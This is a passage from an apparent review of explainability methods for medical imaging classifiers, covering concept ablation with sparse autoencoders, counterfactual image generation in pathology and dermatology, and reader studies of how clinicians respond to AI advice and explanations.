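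The runs tested the maps rather than the removals, so they don't show that removing features from a different dictionary would make the network lose the same predictions. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes a way to check this by pairing each feature with one from a second dictionary, removing each in turn and comparing the resulting changes in the network's output. It counts against the pair if removing the second feature fails to reproduce part of the original change or causes a new one.

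The Gleason system lost little accuracy when it used sparse features. Zafeiriou and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, one on the sparse features and one on the original embeddings. The Grade Group is the overall grade of a biopsy. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Test | Sparse features | Original embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with outlines, same hospital (Dice) | 0.728 | 0.742 |
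| Agreement on Grade Group, same hospital (kappa) | 0.803 | 0.762 |
| Pattern 3, another hospital (Dice) | 0.499 | 0.472 |
| Pattern 4, another hospital (Dice) | 0.658 | 0.623 |
| Pattern 5, another hospital (Dice) | 0.507 | 0.439 |

The original embeddings were slightly better at outlining tissue on slides from the hospital that supplied the training slides, but the sparse features were better at the overall grade and at patterns 4 and 5 from another hospital. A user can therefore test the features without losing much accuracy, at least for this task and this foundation model.

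On a separate set of biopsies, the full system agreed with three pathologists (kappas of 0.75–0.80) about as well as they agreed with one another (0.75–0.84). On images of the same biopsies from one of the other scanners, its kappas with two of the pathologists fell to 0.66 and 0.63. The named features also accounted for less of the activation on that scanner's images. Zafeiriou and colleagues suspect the problem starts in the foundation model, since a network using the original embeddings also did worse.

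### Removing concepts before training

Users can also remove unwanted concepts before the classifier learns. Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, built a slide classifier called ProtoMIL for this purpose. Its sparse autoencoder has 2,048 possible concepts, but only 74 were ever active on 7.7 million tiles of lymph node and prostate tissue. This is few enough for a person to check all of them. The logit is a constant plus the contributions of the concepts:

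contribution of a concept = its weight × Σₖ (attention to tile *k* × activation on tile *k*)

The researchers found five concepts that represented artefacts. On the prostate slides, three of the ten most influential concepts had no diagnostic meaning and represented blurred areas or tissue edges. The researchers set the artefact and irrelevant concepts to zero and retrained the classifier.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
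|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16 (lymph nodes) | 0.907 | 0.926 | 0.918 | 0.913 |
| PANDA (prostate) | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

ProtoMIL worked about as well without these concepts, so they were not necessary for the task. The original model may still have relied on them, because retraining, as in ROAR, let the new model find other evidence. The new model might also recognise blur from a combination of the remaining concepts. A test on slides in which blur is no longer correlated with the diagnosis, like PICASSO's test with folds, would show whether the correction worked.

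ProtoMIL's concept contributions add up exactly to the logit, but removing a concept doesn't necessarily change the logit by that concept's contribution. The model computes its attention weights from the same concepts, so setting a concept to zero can also shift attention to other tiles.

Witte and colleagues used an automatic method to choose which concepts to remove. They zeroed the scanner-related features they had found in prostate tissue and trained a classifier to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. They tried removing from 2 to 3,500 of the 3,840 features. Removing features improved predictions on tissue prepared or scanned in other ways, but the best number to remove depended on whether the new images resembled the training images. A hospital would therefore need some of its own images to choose that number. Removing too many features could also discard signs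 of disease that differ between scanners.

*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) uses concepts that already have names. Its method, SCOPE, rewrites a slide's embedding as a combination of a few of 989 pathology terms plus a remainder. The classifier's last step is linear, so the contributions of the terms and the remainder add up to the logit. If the attention weights stay fixed, subtracting a term's contribution from the logit shows the effect of removing that term without running the classifier again.

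They also compared the names with a random control. On seven tasks in which pathologists already know the relevant tissue features, a language model compared the explanations with descriptions that a pathologist had checked. On a scale from 0 to 1, SCOPE scored 0.50 and explanations built from random terms scored 0.09. An older approach, which measures a tile's similarity to every term separately, scored 0.11. Its terms sounded like pathology but were hardly more accurate than random ones. This comparison measures agreement with textbook knowledge, so it can't show whether a classifier has learned something else.

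### Backup cues and unnamed evidence

A removal with no effect is much harder to interpret than one with a large effect. If either enlarged nuclei or sheets of tumour cells are enough for a tumour prediction, removing one of them from a tile that contains both does not change the prediction. Covering one of two nodules on an X-ray has the same result.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found this kind of resistance in a classifier of aircraft photographs. Removing any one of the selected features from the whole image changed none of the predictions, even on the 50 images that activated the feature most. The features did mark regions that mattered to the predictions, so the evidence was probably spread over many features and regions.

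Removing several features together can expose such backups. In *Mammo-SAE* (2025), a study of breast cancer concepts in mammograms, the model's AUROC fell sharply once more than ten of the most relevant features, out of 16,384, were set to zero. But removing more features also does more general damage, so the random control becomes more important.

Gleason pattern 4 may combine both problems. With all 34 named features removed, the network still assigned pattern 4 in about half of the cases where it had done so before, so it must be able to recognise the pattern from unnamed features. Zafeiriou and colleagues note that pattern 4 is the broadest of the three and that one of its signs, glomeruloid glands, had too few examples for its own set. A pathologist who saw only the maps of the named features would miss a large part of the evidence for this pattern. Restricting the network to named features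 would solve that, but would bring back the problems of an incomplete list.

### Reconstruction error

Decoding the remaining concepts into a new embedding removes the chosen concept, but it also loses whatever the dictionary failed to reproduce. Suppose the probability of tumour is 0.90 for the original embedding, 0.82 for its reconstruction with every concept intact, and 0.55 after one concept is removed. The concept accounts for the fall from 0.82 to 0.55, so comparing 0.55 with 0.90 would exaggerate its effect.

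Adding the lost part back avoids this. If *h* is the original embedding, *ĥ* its reconstruction and *u*ᵢ*d*ᵢ the contribution of concept *i*, the edited embedding is

(*ĥ* − *u*ᵢ*d*ᵢ) + (*h* − *ĥ*) = *h* − *u*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

The reconstruction cancels out, so the edit subtracts the concept and leaves everything else unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* used this correction. PICASSO's edits use only the reconstruction, but its classifiers' outputs changed little when the reconstruction kept the concepts intact.

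The correction can prevent a shortcut from being fully removed. Part of a tissue fold may be in the fifth of the variance that PICASSO's dictionary doesn't capture. Adding back what the dictionary misses could then return some of the fold to the classifier, but leaving it out would also discard information about the tissue.

### Embeddings that no tissue would produce

Setting a concept to zero is more natural than blacking out a patch of lung, because most concepts are inactive on most tiles. But the remaining combination of concepts may still be unnatural. If a researcher removes "tumour cells" from a tile that contains little else, the new embedding represents tissue with almost nothing in it. In a real tile without tumour cells, normal cells would fill that space and activate other concepts. In PICASSO, removing five concepts leaves a tile with 25 active ones, whereas the classifier's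 training tiles all had 30.

As with blacked-out squares on an X-ray, a changed prediction may therefore be partly a reaction to an unfamiliar input. Replacing the activation with its average over many tiles, known as mean ablation, is a less drastic change, but the average can also be unrealistic if the concept is usually either absent or strong. Random removals help because they leave the same number of gaps, though those gaps may not be equally unusual. It would also help to find real tiles that closely match the original except for the missing concept, and compare the classifier's output on them with its output on the edited embedding.

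## Changing concepts in the image, and whether this explains better than a heatmap

Setting a concept to zero changes the image's embedding, a list of numbers that a doctor can't interpret by eye. Some researchers therefore turn the edited embedding back into a picture. This counterfactual image is a generated version of the original that makes the classifier give a different answer. Supporters present it as an improvement on heatmaps, which they consider static.

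### The "static" criticism

The most common criticism of heatmaps is that they show where the evidence is but not what it consists of. Qin and colleagues add that even the location is useless when the map highlights the entire slide. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, warn that confirmation bias may lead people to overrate a classifier when they see what they expect in its map. Sun and colleagues object that attention maps don't let users change something and see what happens.

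These complaints are strongest when features overlap or spread across the image. Dermatologists judge a skin lesion partly by its number of colours and by irregular networks of pigment, which can occupy the same pixels. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues argue in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* that heatmaps are poorly suited to such features. Su-In Lee, who co-led that work, considers heatmaps sufficient for many uses but not for dermatology, according to *More than skin deep* (2024), a university news article from the Allen School.

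The term "static" also fits some heatmaps better than others. A plain gradient map or an attention map is computed from the unaltered image, while occlusion, LIME and SHAP intervene on the image by hiding parts of it. A user who doubts the result can cover another region or ask for a map of a different diagnosis. But hiding parts of an image can't test the effect of a feature that is absent from it, or change one feature of a region and leave the rest of that region in place.

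Counterfactuals can also produce heatmaps. *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging* describes methods that subtract a counterfactual image from the original to highlight the differences. *Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology* uses a "counterfactual heat-map" to show what would have to change for a cell to fall into another class. Whether an explanation is a heatmap therefore matters less than whether it tests a change.

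### Adding and removing real tiles

*Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents HIPPO, a method for answering "what if" questions about slides without generating images. HIPPO removes tiles from a slide or copies them in from another, then reruns the classifier. Like the tile-removal test for slide heatmaps, it doesn't need grey boxes to cover what is removed.

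Kaczmarzyk and colleagues removed tiles from slides to test whether they were necessary for a prediction, and added tiles to other slides to test whether they were sufficient for it. They tested classifiers of lymph node metastases built on six foundation models. The best classifier using the foundation model UNI made no errors on the 129 test slides. But when the researchers copied one tumour tile, 128 micrometres wide, into each of the 80 normal slides, it missed the tumour in 33. They used the same tile in every slide, so the experiment shows a weakness but not how common it is.

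They then cut the tumour out of the 22 slides with large metastases. UNI still classified nine of them as positive, but only three when the researchers also removed the tissue within about a millimetre of the tumour. The surrounding tissue evidently influenced the classifier, but as with the normal tiles that Luo and colleagues copied between slides, this isn't necessarily a shortcut.

In another case, a heatmap and an intervention worked well together. A classifier built on a different foundation model had missed a metastasis, and its attention was concentrated on fat. The heatmap alone couldn't show whether the fat had caused the error, but removing the fat tiles corrected the prediction. Adding the same fat to other positive slides turned a few correct predictions into misses, from 1 of 46 with one foundation model to 5 of 30 with another.

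The clearest case against relying on attention comes from a planted shortcut. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues put a blue square, like a pathologist's pen mark, on every slide without a metastasis and trained a new classifier, which separated the two classes perfectly. Its attention maps highlighted the metastases, but removing the metastases left its predictions unchanged.

That removal ruled out the tumour as the evidence, but it didn't identify the blue square as the cue. On a positive slide, the cue is the absence of a square, which can't be marked on a map or revealed by removing something from the image. To find it, someone would have to think of adding a square to the slide.

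The HIPPO paper acknowledges the method's limits. The altered slides may not correspond to any tissue change that could occur in a patient, and the method doesn't suit aggregators that use the positions of the tiles. HIPPO also treats each tile as a unit, so if a tile contains both irregular glands and lymphocytes, it can't change one without the other.

### How SCALE edits a slide

SCALE, the method of Qin and colleagues, changes the tissue inside the tiles. The user picks a target, such as "tumour" for a slide that the classifier called normal. The method then has six steps:

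1. **Choose a concept.** For every concept in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, average its activation over each training slide, giving more weight to tiles with more attention. Pick the concept whose average is highest in the target class relative to the original class.
2. **Choose the tiles.** Rank the slide's tiles by the classifier's own attention weights and start from the top.
3. **Steer the embedding.** Move each chosen tile's concept activations towards those of typical tiles for the concept, and convert the result back into an embedding.
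4. **Generate new tissue.** Give the edited embedding to a diffusion model, a network that learned to turn random noise into images and here follows the embeddings it receives.
5. **Blend the edit into its surroundings.** Work through overlapping windows of 4 by 4 tiles. Replace the 2 by 2 centre completely, and mix 10% of the new image into the ring around it.
6. **Run the classifier again.** Compute new embeddings from the generated tissue and pass them to the unchanged classifier.

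The steering in step 3 uses two formulas:

*z*′ = (1 − *s*)*z* + *s* × *p*

*x*′ = (1 − *β*)*x* + *β* × decoded(*z*′)

Here *z* is the tile's list of concept activations and *x* is its original embedding. The prototype *p* is the average of these lists over the ten training tiles that express the chosen concept most strongly. Qin and colleagues normally set *s* to 0.9 and *β* to 0.1.

Suppose a tile has activations of 5 for regular glands, 2 for lymphocytes and 0 for irregular glands, and the prototype for irregular glands is (0, 1, 6). The steered activations are (0.5, 1.1, 5.4). The edit adds irregular glands, but it also removes most of the regular ones and almost half of the lymphocytes. The second formula then keeps 90% of the original embedding, so the prototype supplies only about 9% of what the diffusion model receives.

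Qin and colleagues use the whole prototype because changing a single feature often produced visible artefacts or unintended changes in the tissue. This makes better images, but a changed prediction could then be due to any combination of the differences between the ten prototype tiles and the original. Kim and colleagues raise one concept at a time in PICASSO's image generator, and the lymphocytes in their images become steadily denser. Because they use a different dictionary, foundation model and generator, it's unclear from these two studies whether single concepts can generally be steered.

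The blending in step 5 makes the picture more credible because each window starts from the slide as already edited, so neighbouring edits fit together. Qin and colleagues measured the extra jump in brightness at window borders on a scale from 0 to 255. It was 3.70 with their method and 18.92 when they generated every window from the original image.

### How much tissue has to change

Qin and colleagues tested nine directions of change on 134 slides from 101 patients. They edited a growing share of each slide's tiles and recorded the average probability of the target class.

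| Direction of change | Response of the classifier |
|---|---|
| Prostate, Gleason pattern 4 to 5 | Above 0.9 after editing about 1% of tiles |
| Colon, normal to tumour | Close to 1 after about 6% |
| Kidney, normal to tumour | Close to 1 after about 25% |
| Breast, normal to tumour | About 0.9 after 25% |
| Lung, normal to tumour | About 0.9 after 25% |
| Head and neck, HPV-positive to negative | Close to 1 after 50% |
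| Head and neck, HPV-negative to positive | Above 0.5 only after 50%; about 0.7 after 100% |
| Prostate, patterns 1–3 to 4 | Gradual rise |
| Prostate, patterns 1–3 to 5 | Gradual rise |

A heatmap of the original slide can't provide such a dose-response curve. A little tumour is enough to turn a colon slide positive, which makes sense because a real slide with a small tumour is positive too. The shares also look small partly because SCALE edits the most attended tiles first, and 1% of the tiles may hold far more than 1% of the attention. Editing random tiles instead never worked better and often worked worse. The gap was largest for the change from HPV-negative to HPV-positive.

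That direction is the hardest to interpret. Even with every tile edited, the classifier gave HPV a probability of only about 0.7. The classifier may rely on a sign of HPV that the chosen concept leaves out, or the diffusion model may draw the concept badly, so an edit with little effect is as ambiguous as an ablation with little effect.

Only the HPV classifier was tested in both directions. All four tumour tests go from normal to tumour, and all three prostate tests go towards a more dangerous pattern. A developer investigating a false alarm needs the reverse, a change that turns a "tumour" prediction back into "normal".

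### What the pathologists judged

Six pathologists assessed 30 cases from the HPV, prostate and colon tasks without knowing which method had produced which image. Two pathologists assessed each case, giving 60 assessments. They rated SCALE's image as more plausible than both alternatives in 55 of the 60 assessments, and found the edited image more consistent with the target class than the original in 58.

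Both alternatives were variants of SCALE. One steered a single feature, which had a known tendency to produce artefacts, and the other generated each window separately, which left visible seams. The result of 55 out of 60 supports SCALE's design choices but is not a comparison with heatmaps or real tissue. The second question was also an easy test, because the original image came from the opposite class.

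These judgments of plausibility show that SCALE can generate recognisable tissue of the requested kind, but not that the pathologists understood the classifier better afterwards. Pathologists need to recognise the tissue in a counterfactual before they can interpret it.

### Editing tiles from colorectal tumours

MoPaDi, a method by Žigutytė and colleagues, generates counterfactuals without a dictionary of concepts. One network turns a tile into 512 numbers, and a diffusion model turns these numbers back into the tile. To make a counterfactual, the software shifts the numbers in the direction that raises the classifier's logit for the target class fastest, and the diffusion model generates a new tile from the shifted numbers. Pathologists name the changes afterwards.

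Their main example is a classifier for microsatellite instability, a DNA-repair fault that serves as a biomarker in colorectal cancer. When they pushed tiles towards "unstable", glands disappeared, solid growth and mucus increased, and software counted more immune cells. Pathologists already associate these features with the condition. The classifier was only moderately accurate (AUROC 0.73), so Žigutytė and colleagues use the images to audit the classifier, not to draw conclusions about the disease.

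Many of the generated tiles also changed colour, apparently because hospitals stain tissue differently. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers made two hybrids of each pair of images, one with only the new stain and one with only the new tissue structure. Suppose the logit is 1 for the original, 9 for the counterfactual, 2 with only the new stain and 7 with only the new structure. The stain's contribution is the average of its effect on the original and its effect once the structure has changed:

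stain = ½ × [(2 − 1) + (9 − 7)] = 1.5

structure = ½ × [(7 − 1) + (9 − 2)] = 6.5

The changes from structure and stain add up to the total change of 8. Across 108 patients, the median change towards "unstable" was 8.9, with medians of 7.4 from structure and 1.1 from stain. The classifier therefore responded mainly to structure, although software can't separate structure from stain perfectly.

The study also tested whether its generated tiles could pass for real tissue, which SCALE's reader study did not. Four raters, three of them pathologists, tried to tell 150 generated tiles from 150 real ones. They mistook 41.7% of the generated tiles for real, compared with about 50% expected if they had guessed "real" and "generated" equally often.

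A generated image can look realistic even when the transformation is incomplete. Žigutytė and colleagues changed images of squamous lung tumours into "adenocarcinoma", and some kept features that a pathologist would not expect in adenocarcinoma, even though the classifier labelled them as adenocarcinoma. They suggest that the classifier relies more on other features. A counterfactual that looked perfect would have hidden this useful information.

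MoPaDi edits single tiles and reports the prediction the classifier would make from that tile alone. An edit that flips a tile's prediction may leave the prediction for the whole slide unchanged. SCALE measures the effect on the whole slide, which is its main technical advance over MoPaDi.

### Auditing skin-lesion classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues used counterfactual images to audit five classifiers of skin lesions, including two smartphone apps. For each photograph, a generator produced one version that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Two dermatologists then examined thousands of these pairs and described the differences in their own words.

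Comparing the two generated versions with each other guards against artifacts introduced by the generator. If the generator blurs everything slightly, both versions are blurred, so the blur doesn't look like evidence for either diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues also trained the generator to change only attributes that move the prediction in the intended direction.

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and it made most of them more likely to predict melanoma. Dermatologists also consider it a sign of melanoma. But the dermatologists found that hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and a pink tint affected some predictions too. A heatmap can't show the tint as a distinct region because it covers the whole photograph.

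The researchers then tested the effect of tint without the generator, by shifting the colour of 20,260 photographs with a formula and running the classifiers again. Making the images pinker shifted one classifier's predictions towards "benign" and those of one of the apps towards "malignant", as in the counterfactuals. This is stronger evidence than a flipped prediction alone, because the formula changed only the colour.

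They couldn't do the same for most other attributes, and some remained entangled. The malignant versions often had darker skin around the lesion, so the classifiers could be responding to skin tone, lighting or both, and we can't tell which from the images. The audit also covered only successful edits, since the researchers discarded pairs that failed to change the prediction or contained artefacts.

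### What a changed prediction establishes

A counterfactual shows that some change is enough to alter the prediction. It doesn't show that the original prediction rested on the same feature, or that no other feature would have had the same effect. Suppose a tumour classifier computes

*y* = −2 + 4 × (irregular glands) + 4 × (pen mark)

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A normal slide without a pen mark has a logit of −2 and a probability of 0.12. Adding irregular glands raises the probability to 0.88, and a pathologist sees a sensible explanation. Another normal slide, with a pen mark, also gets 0.88. The first slide's counterfactual gives no hint of this error, because nobody added a pen mark. SCALE steers towards the one concept most associated with the target class, so it can easily miss a second cue.

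Counterfactuals are better at showing that a classifier ignores something it should use. The classifier trained with blue squares would presumably still call a normal slide negative after someone added a tumour, because the square would still be there. Qin and colleagues note more generally that an unchanged prediction after an appropriate edit may reveal a fault. Copying in real tumour tiles, as HIPPO does, is a better way to run this test than generating a tumour, because the generator can't then be the cause of a failure.

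The generator may also make unintended changes. When SCALE edited 48 tiles in a region of at most 64, the average pixel changed by 49 on a scale from 0 to 255, about a fifth of the full range, so the software redrew much of the tissue. One control would be to regenerate the same tiles from their original embeddings and check that the prediction stays the same. Running the classifier directly on the steered embeddings would show how much of the effect comes from redrawing the image.

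Another concern is that SCALE's dictionary, diffusion model and classifiers all use embeddings from the same foundation model, UNI2-h. Some of the resulting blind spots are harmless, because a classifier built on UNI2-h can't use a feature that UNI2-h doesn't encode. The greater risk is that the diffusion model draws tissue with faint patterns that UNI2-h wrongly encodes as tumour. Passing the image back through UNI2-h would then seem to confirm that it shows tumour. The pathologists' review makes this less likely but can't rule out patterns too faint to see.

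Žigutytė and colleagues addressed this by testing their edited tiles on three other classifiers, each built on a different foundation model. All three classifiers' predictions shifted towards the intended class. But these classifiers were trained on the same slides, so they could all rely on the same shortcut, such as one hospital's stain. Their agreement also shows only that the new tissue resembles the target class, and doesn't identify which part of that tissue the original classifier used.

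### Comparisons with heatmaps on the same task

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using classifiers that had missed an IDH gene mutation in 38 brain tumour samples. They removed 20% of the tiles from each sample, chosen either by attention or by HIPPO's search, which repeatedly removes the tile whose absence most raises the predicted probability of a mutation. Removing the tiles chosen by HIPPO corrected 76% of the errors, compared with 16% for those chosen by attention. With a transformer aggregator, the figures were 82% for HIPPO, 18% for last-layer attention and 27% for attention rollout.

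HIPPO had a large advantage because its search selects tiles by the same effect that the test measures. Attention is also a weak baseline. Relevance propagation would have been a stronger one, since it ranked well above attention in the benchmark by Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues. HIPPO's search ranks existing tiles, and the researchers draw its results as heatmaps. The comparison is good evidence for testing tiles instead of trusting attention weights, but it doesn't evaluate changing concepts.

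There is less evidence on counterfactual images. Qin and colleagues include no heatmap among their baselines. Žigutytė and colleagues show Grad-CAM maps beside some counterfactuals only as an illustration, and they call a user study comparing the two an important next step. DeGrave and colleagues "surmise" that heatmaps would have missed most of the attributes they found. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner scored both kinds of explanation in their test of planted marks, and SHAP did better. However, the scores mainly measured how well each explanation located the mark, which is what heatmaps are designed to do.

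None of these studies shows that people understand a classifier better after changing its concepts than after seeing a good heatmap. The case for editing concepts is convincing for some questions, because only an edit can test a feature that is absent from the slide, and a heatmap can't separate gland shape from stain within the same tile. But if a developer suspects that a pen mark is affecting the classifier, removing the marked tiles is quicker and avoids using a generator, which could introduce other changes.

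A fair test would be to train slide classifiers with several hidden cues, some confined to one spot and some spread through the tissue. One group of pathologists would get signed heatmaps and the option to remove tiles, and another would get concept edits. Both groups would then predict how each classifier responds to new slides. If Qin and colleagues are right, the group with concept edits should do better, at least on the cues spread through the tissue.

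## What explanations do for clinicians

Pathologists have judged SCALE's generated tissue plausible and most of Histoscope's features coherent, but these ratings don't show that the explanations help anyone diagnose better. Testing this requires a reader study, in which clinicians diagnose cases with and without an AI system's help and researchers check their answers against a reference diagnosis.

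### Separating the answer from the explanation

An AI system's answer can change a clinician's diagnosis even when it comes with no explanation. qER, a commercial tool for head CT scans, lists the abnormalities it finds and marks them on the scan. In a study by Novak (2026), readers saw the list and the marks together, so the results don't separate the effect of the marks from that of the list.

To separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's answer, a study needs three conditions: no AI, the answer alone, and the answer with an explanation. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues used this design in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025). Ten sonographers estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 to 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimates. Adding explanations that compared the image with typical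 examples reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further change was not statistically significant. Without the middle condition, the whole improvement of 9.2 days would have appeared to come from the explanations.

Researchers also have to separate cases where the AI is right from cases where it is wrong. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and a reader and the AI disagree on *D* cases. In each of them, exactly one is right. Let *q* be the share in which the AI is right, and let *s*_R and *s*_W be how often the reader switches to the AI's answer when it is right and when it is wrong. Then

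change in correct diagnoses = *D* × [*q* × *s*_R − (1 − *q*) × *s*_W]

The table applies this to 20 disagreements.

| Effect of the explanation | Switches when AI is right | Switches when AI is wrong | Change if AI is right in 14 of 20 | Change if AI is right in 8 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | +4 | −2 |
| Makes the AI more persuasive | 80% | 80% | +6.4 | −3.2 |
| Helps the reader judge the AI | 80% | 20% | +10 | +4 |

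An explanation that only makes clinicians more likely to follow the AI will still raise their average accuracy if the AI is right in most of the cases where they disagree. Higher average accuracy therefore doesn't show that clinicians have become better at telling when the AI is right. It also doesn't show how often they follow wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject correct advice (under-reliance).

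### The argument against explaining single predictions

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) that current explanations can't justify trusting a decision about an individual patient. A heatmap doesn't show which feature of the highlighted area mattered, so doctors tend to assume that the AI used the one they would have used. Their confidence then comes from their own reading of the X-ray rather than from anything the map shows about the AI.

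Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help describe a model's general behaviour. For decisions about patients, they instead want thorough validation on new data from the original source and on data from elsewhere. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper that weighs both sides, adds that explanations may make wrong predictions harder to recognise. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, say after-the-fact explanations give users "ersatz understanding".

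The fullest reply comes from Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They concede much of the point about images, since a single pixel means nothing and a doctor who recognises a kidney can't know whether the AI did too. Health records are different because, if an explanation names a patient's glucose level, the doctor can judge whether that was a sensible reason.

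They also reply, more generally, that hospitals can use both validation and explanation. Explanations can expose an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial, and doctors who see odd reasons in daily use can report faults that were not found in the trial. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that used a priest's visit as a strong sign of imminent death. Validation at hospitals with the same customs could easily fail to reveal this, and the model would fail wherever the customs differed.

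The priest example is a good argument for showing explanations to developers and auditors, which Ghassemi and colleagues don't oppose. It is a weaker argument for showing them to a doctor treating one patient. Concept-based methods address the objection more directly because a value for "irregular border" is more like a glucose level than a highlighted area is. This works only if the value measures the concept it is named after, and leakage can prevent that. Experiments are needed to determine whether doctors then make better decisions.

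### Heatmaps and wrong advice

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps keep doctors from being misled by a biased model in a 2023 study in *JAMA*. Michigan Engineering quotes Wiens, one of the researchers, on the hope that explanations might help clinicians notice a model's incorrect reasoning. The researchers gave 457 clinicians in 13 US states written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays, and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, including one that linked pneumonia to an age of 80 or over.

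| AI support | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased predictions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bihorac (2026) likewise concludes in *When you work with intelligent machines* that showing the areas the model had used did little to help.

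*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) compared two types of explanation by asking 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to assess chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Local explanations marked the relevant part of the patient's X-ray, while global ones showed similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the advice was wrong, physicians did no better with local explanations (23.6% correct) than with global ones (26.1%). They also trusted local explanations more readily, whether or not the advice was right.

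### Lay people and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared four kinds of support: the AI's answer and confidence alone, or accompanied by a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images or a written explanation. In the first experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 photographs of skin showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the 12. The table gives the change in the participants' accuracy in percentage points.

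| Support | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. The average effects on accuracy are positive because the AI was usually right. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right 60% of the time, Grad-CAM would slightly lower their accuracy (0.6 × 9.5 − 0.4 × 15.3 = −0.4 points). Grad-CAM's effect also differed little from that of the AI's answer alone, so most of the effect came from the answer.

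GPT-4V, a 2023 language model that can process images, wrote the explanations after a separate classifier had made the prediction. It could describe the mole and argue for the prediction, but it had no access to how the classifier had reached it. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's uneven shape as a sign of melanoma. This explanation was plausible to a lay person, but there was no basis for treating it as faithful to the classifier.

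In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses in their own words. Unaided, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and AI support raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the AI's answer alone and 17.7 with written explanations. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with the answer alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.268).

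Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. The comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence of resilience, because the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did.

Xu and colleagues also found that the most "deferential" participants had been the least accurate without AI. Their definition explains part of this, since it includes anyone who was wrong on every case the AI got wrong. A physician with an 11.5% chance of being right on each case would get both of two such cases wrong 78% of the time, even without seeing the AI's advice.

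### Brain scans and under-reliance

A trial on brain scans, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, found the opposite problem. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) describes its design. The 125 participants were 50 radiologists and 75 trainees and doctors from other specialties. Each looked for bleeding in the same 50 head CT scans in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's answer, and with the answer plus annotations on the scan.

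In *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, Yesil (2026) reports that the AI's advice was right on 80% of scans. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. With such advice, a reader who would otherwise be right on 80% of scans would be right on about 88%. Confidence also rose, while reading time didn't change significantly.

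The odds ratio combines the effects of the answer and the annotations, so it does not isolate the effect of the explanations. Gaube and colleagues report that annotated advice reduced under-reliance and helped most on difficult scans with bleeding. This is evidence that marking a finding is useful, but it does not show that the marks were faithful, because an annotation can help by drawing the eye to a small bleed whether or not the classifier used that spot.

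Readers lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. This partly depends on how often the AI was right, which was on 40 of the 50 scans. A reader who rejects 10% of the correct advice (four scans) and accepts 30% of the wrong advice (three scans) makes more errors by rejecting advice than by accepting it, despite being quite easy to mislead. If the AI were right on only half the scans, the same rates would produce 2.5 errors from rejecting correct advice and 7.5 from accepting wrong advice.

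*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) also reports under-reliance. Professional radiologists did no better on average with AI predictions, although extra information about the patient did help them. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. If a radiologist and an AI have both responded to the same shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions. A heatmap might reveal this overlap, but the radiologist would still have to account for it.

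### Studies of concepts and counterfactuals

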